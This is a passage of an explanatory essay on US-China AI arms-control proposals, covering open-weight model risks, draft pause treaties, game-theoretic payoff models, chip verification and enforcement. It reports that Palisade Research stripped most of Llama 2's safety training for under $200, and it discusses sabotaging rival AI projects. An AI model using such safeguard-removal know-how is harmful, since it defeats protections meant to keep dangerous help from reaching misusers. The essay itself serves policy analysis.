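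It can also be hard to tell a criminal from a government's contractor. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of Chinese security agencies. A government that employs such people would have an incentive to protect them, as Russia protected Assad.

Security Council Resolution 1540 could serve as a model for an AI rule aimed at non-state groups. Adopted under Chapter VII in 2004, it requires every state, including the permanent members, to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. A committee reviews how states carry this out, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for failing to do so. An AI version could require every government to make developers test for dangerous capabilities and protect the models that have them.

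Restricting other states would be harder than restricting terrorists. The United States would probably want to restrict North Korea, Iran and Russia, but China values its ties to all three. China might in turn object to American sales of AI chips to the Gulf states. A pact that denied advanced chips to nonmembers would raise a more basic problem, because the United States would first have to decide that China should be a member.

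ABC News quotes analysts who see AI-assisted terrorism as a threat to both countries. But one of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks it is very difficult for the two "to take aggressive action together" because both countries value AI for global competition. So far the proposals closest to government policy involve only shared testing methods, common definitions and warnings.

### Why open-weight models would make China pay first

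Syria and Iran held the weapons or materials that worried the great powers, whereas the most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China. Even an agreement aimed entirely at outsiders would therefore limit its members, because the two governments would have to restrict the companies that make a dangerous model to keep it from a terrorist.

The restrictions would affect the two countries differently. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse a request, block a customer or fix a safeguard. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Palisade Research removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without noticeably reducing its general ability.

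A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would take away an important way for Chinese companies to compete. Free downloads attract foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to China. These customers also supply the computing power to run the models, which helps Chinese companies that are short of chips. American export controls therefore make limits on open weights harder for China to accept.

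American companies selling access to closed models would lose much less, and might gain customers as free alternatives disappeared. China could reasonably see such a ban the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a rule that applied equally to everyone but preserved an American advantage.

The burden would also fall on the United States, where companies publish open-weight models that many businesses and researchers depend on. Closed models can help criminals too, so a fair agreement would make American companies screen customers and monitor misuse. The Chinese government also has reasons to worry about what its companies release. Its AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI.

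A narrower rule could reduce the drawbacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training a model, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse questions. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and it kept its other abilities. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so the method is only a partial defence.

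China could accept this kind of rule for biology without giving up open-weight models. Cyberattacks are a harder case because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Removing that skill would make a model worse at ordinary programming, one of its most valuable uses.

China could also restrict its most dangerous open-weight releases in return for better access to chips, much as Iran accepted nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both subjects out of the talks, which might make a first meeting easier but would rule out this exchange. Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Any binding rules that resulted would restrict companies in both countries.

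### The countries left out

An agreement between two governments to keep advanced AI from everyone else would look to many countries like a monopoly. China has been encouraging this objection. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

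Li's proposal is better evidence of what China thinks other countries want to hear than of what those countries think. But the message seems to appeal to them. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI capabilities. Their experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives them reason to distrust a promise that the leading powers will share a technology or restrain themselves later.

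Joining the United States in such an agreement would therefore hurt China diplomatically, because China has presented itself as the country that shares AI. The United States would have less of a reputation for sharing AI to lose, but it has rejected the wider forum China prefers. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

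The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Few governments would openly defend a terrorist's access to such help, and developing countries could still use AI for medicine, farming or education. The objection is much stronger if the two powers restrict general-purpose models or the chips used to train them, since nobody can remove a general-purpose model's military uses without losing some civilian ones.

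Other countries could also refuse to cooperate. The United States and China would need the Security Council to make an AI rule binding on every state, and Britain, France or Russia could veto it. The French company Mistral publishes open-weight models, so France would have a commercial reason to resist a ban on them. Without the Council's approval, the United States and China could withhold new chips and models from countries that refused, but any weights those countries had already downloaded would keep working.

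## Proposals to limit AI development in the United States and China

The official agreements leave the United States and China free to build more capable AI. Researchers outside government have proposed much stricter agreements, under which the two countries would limit the training of new models and inspect each other's data centres. Two detailed examples are a draft treaty from 2025 and a scenario from 2026 called Plan A. Both aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, until researchers know how to control it.

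### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

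| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The proposal would let people keep using those models but bar companies from training larger successors. The naval powers made a similar choice in 1922, when they kept much of their fleets and stopped building battleships.

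To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller owners could do little unobserved. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

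The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues consider the ban necessary because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which anyone would check. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new training method may exist only in a few lines of code, which are harder for inspectors to find than battleships or missile launchers.

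| Part of the treaty | Whom it restricts | What the United States and China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Members | More capable general-purpose models |
| Limits on research | Members | Their scientists' freedom to improve AI methods |
| Chip registers and inspections | Members | Secrecy about their data centres |
| Ban on supplying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members | Outsiders | Export sales |
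| Sanctions, and stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project | Outsiders, and members that break the rules | Money, and possibly peace with the target |

The limits on outsiders are meant to keep them from catching up while the members restrain themselves. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody restrained the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the nuclear powers restricted others while keeping their own weapons.

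The United States and China would have much more say than other members. They would start as the only members of the executive council, each with a veto, and their inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs everywhere. Countries such as France or India would therefore have to accept rules controlled by two rival powers, though the same rules would apply to both powers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under their proposal. They say that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

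### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a slower route to a similar pause, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

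The draft treaty would stop the largest training runs immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, under which the two countries would agree in 2029 to develop AI together at a controlled speed, pause in 2035 when it reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Existing companies would keep training and selling models, but only in data centres that both governments monitored. The governments would jointly raise a ceiling on capability. During the pause, they would use large numbers of expert-level AI systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

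*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by project contributor Scott Alexander, explains how each side would check on the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so auditors could track new chips from the start. Sales records and electricity use would help them find existing ones. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a programme winning at less than 10% in its scenario. These figures depend on how quickly hidden researchers could improve their methods, which is hard to forecast.

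Other countries would take part without a real vote, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology.

Alexander thinks China could agree because it shares some American fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the United States would be giving up its lead, so it would need some other motive for signing. A reader commenting on the project's blog suggested that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which would then gain from the deal even if it cheated and its secret programme failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticises the plan for having no real procedures for making decisions, even though the two governments would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling.

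### When danger makes restraint worthwhile

The United States might sign an agreement to limit AI development if it thought that winning the race was too dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war, or losing control of the AI it builds. If that is right, a limit on AI could serve each country's own interests, much as keeping nuclear weapons from Iran once did.

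In the first hypothetical case, two powers want to deny a weapon to a third state. Success is worth 5 to each but requires both to act, and each loses 1 in trade if it acts.

| | The other power acts | The other power does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If both powers are acting, either one would reduce its payoff from 4 to 0 by stopping. A power should act if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the other will.

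With AI, each country can also gain by getting ahead of the other. Suppose a country gains 10 if it races alone and loses 10 if only the other races. If both race, each wastes 2. Each country loses 100 in a catastrophe, which has probability *p* if one country races and *q* if both do.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | With *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | With *p* = 15%, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
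| It races alone | 10 − 100*p* | 5 | −5 |
| It holds back alone | −10 − 100*p* | −15 | −25 |
| Both race | −2 − 100*q* | −10 | −22 |

At the lower level of danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get −10, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would do little to change this without a way to detect and punish cheating.

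At the higher level, a country that abandons mutual restraint lowers its payoff from 0 to −5, so it has no reason to cheat as long as it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to race, it should still race, because −22 is better than −25. This is an assurance game, like denying a weapon to an outsider. The game takes this form once *p* passes 10%, the point where the expected loss from a catastrophe equals the prize.

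The shared-danger reply is therefore sound in principle, because a limit on members can create the same kind of incentives as a limit on outsiders. But a limit on members requires more trust. With *p* = 15% and *q* = 20%, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 37.5% likely to do the same. With *p* = 11% and *q* = 16%, that threshold rises to 75%. Inspections would still be valuable because they could give each country the confidence it lacks.

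Both governments would have to believe in the danger. If Washington thinks *p* is 5% while Beijing thinks it is 15%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best response is to race too. Experts also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI more capable than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

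The size of the prize matters too. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. In the example, raising the prize from 10 to 50 would move the switching point from 10% to 50%. The argument is most persuasive when the rival is already racing, since joining in then raises the risk only from *p* to *q*. A country that starts a race while its rival holds back creates the danger itself. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more to gain from restraint than the Lowy article implies.

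### How long a pause could last

Even a government that wanted a pause would need time to respond if the other government cheated. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to estimate how much time it would have, using Plan A as an example.

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because the follower's early progress comes mostly from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower starts cheating later, it has more chips and catches up faster. The leader therefore has less time to respond the longer the pause lasts, even though neither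 country's AI has visibly changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, which monitoring can overcome if it is good and cheap enough.

1. A cheat gets 1.0 if the other country catches it in time, and 3.2 otherwise. Complying pays at least as well when the chance of getting caught is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
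2. If monitors would discover secret development at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is about 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556.
4. The follower's catch-up time must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

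| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below the critical window and the pause becomes worth less than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Other assumptions give very different results.

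| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause in the example |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |
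| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the shrinking window would be a problem in any pause in which both countries kept adding chips. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking in this model, though hidden improvements in training methods could still shrink it.

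The model is optimistic in some ways. It includes the cost of monitoring but omits the secrets that inspectors might learn, which are central to Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. That would hardly reassure a government that thought one success would be disastrous.

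The pause would be easier to maintain in one respect if the danger were greater. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. By the same formula, a country would gain nothing by cheating once that chance reached about 34%, so monitoring would no longer be needed to deter it.

### How an agreement would end

Most proposals for a pause have more detail on how to start it than on how to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties for guidance. None specified how to tell that the treaty had served its purpose and could end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

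Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions before the five years ended, they could extend the limit for two years or let it expire. A member could also withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice.

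The notice period is about as long as the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. Finke wants the members to be able to restart before an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips can catch up. Without such an outsider, he would not include a right to withdraw. A limit on members may therefore need an escape clause if the limit on outsiders could fail.

An open withdrawal would be less dangerous than secret development, because the other country could restart at the same time. But a country that had already prepared could use the notice period to get ahead. The five-year term is also much longer than the pause holds in Gan's main example, so members might have to improve monitoring or revise the agreement well before the term ended.

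### Inspecting a rival's data centres

Inspectors could begin some of the verification soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and most of the methods need years of research. A country could also cheat by dividing a large training run among many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small data centres as well.

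One promising method would limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. They could still be used to answer users' questions, but not usefully for a large training run. Inspectors would check one physical feature and learn little else, as with the X-ray scanner in the INF Treaty, so they would not need to see a company's code. Another method is to repeat part of a company's declared work in a data centre that both countries trust, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could easily create one.

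The draft treaty would expose more, because inspectors from both countries could examine the code and data of every medium-sized training run and remember what they saw, even though they could not take copies away. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think that research done now could reduce both the costs and the security concerns of inspection. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. A limit on training in large data centres might therefore be easier to verify than the promise about military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

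Monitoring would fall mostly on the United States if it had most of the chips. In a 2025 survey of large AI computers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. At that five-to-one ratio, about five sixths of the computing power to be monitored in the two countries would be American. If each country hid 1.5% of its chips, the hidden American stock would be five times as large as the Chinese one. China could reasonably demand closer inspection of American chips than it would have to accept of its own, and American companies would have more secrets at risk.

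The same imbalance could make an agreement easier to maintain. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If China acquired as many chips as the United States, the two countries would share the burden of inspection more evenly, but each would have less time to respond to cheating.

Critics also doubt that China would keep its word. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has repeatedly taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to stop other countries from enforcing the other terms. Both proposals assume that each side might cheat, so a poor record alone does not make them useless, and inspectors might expose a breach that trade officials would have missed. The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, because exposing a breach would not stop China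 from resisting the consequences. China could raise the same doubt about the United States, which left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within its main limits.

### Who could punish a breach

Either country could veto Security Council action against it. The executive council in the draft treaty has the same weakness. Its main decisions require consensus, and Article III requires its approval for surprise inspections of suspicious sites. Read on its own, this article would let a country block an inspection of itself.

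Finke expects reputation to be a great power's main reason to comply. Sanctions could add to the pressure, but the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. If one country broke the agreement, the other could also resume AI development, as the superpowers could resume building weapons when a treaty failed.

The threat to resume becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous. In the invented example with *p* = 15% and *q* = 20%, a country whose rival is racing does better by joining in. If *q* rises to 25%, joining in brings −27 and holding back brings −25, so it would rather be left behind. Gan finds the same problem in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the risks are much higher and a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months of the pause, the leader would not carry out its threat to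 restart. After that, safety research has made a race less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but the pause can then last only until month 10.4.

A state could also attack a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The strategy treats rival powers differently from outsiders such as terrorists, whom it seeks to keep from obtaining dangerous AI. A state would have to detect a rival's progress in time to act, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. Sabotage could also lead to war between nuclear powers.

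Under Plan A, the two countries would make their data centres easy to disable before any dispute began. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would go to Canada. Each country could shut down or destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own as a result. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. It is meant to address the risk that, if the agreement collapsed, the large stock of chips built up under it could make AI progress extremely fast.

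Unlike resuming the race, carrying out this threat would make a catastrophe from AI less likely. But the threat would also require the United States and China to place some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that the exposed data centres could invite seizure, a first strike, or destruction after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be deliberately vulnerable. A government that thought its rival was about to destroy them would have a reason to act first.
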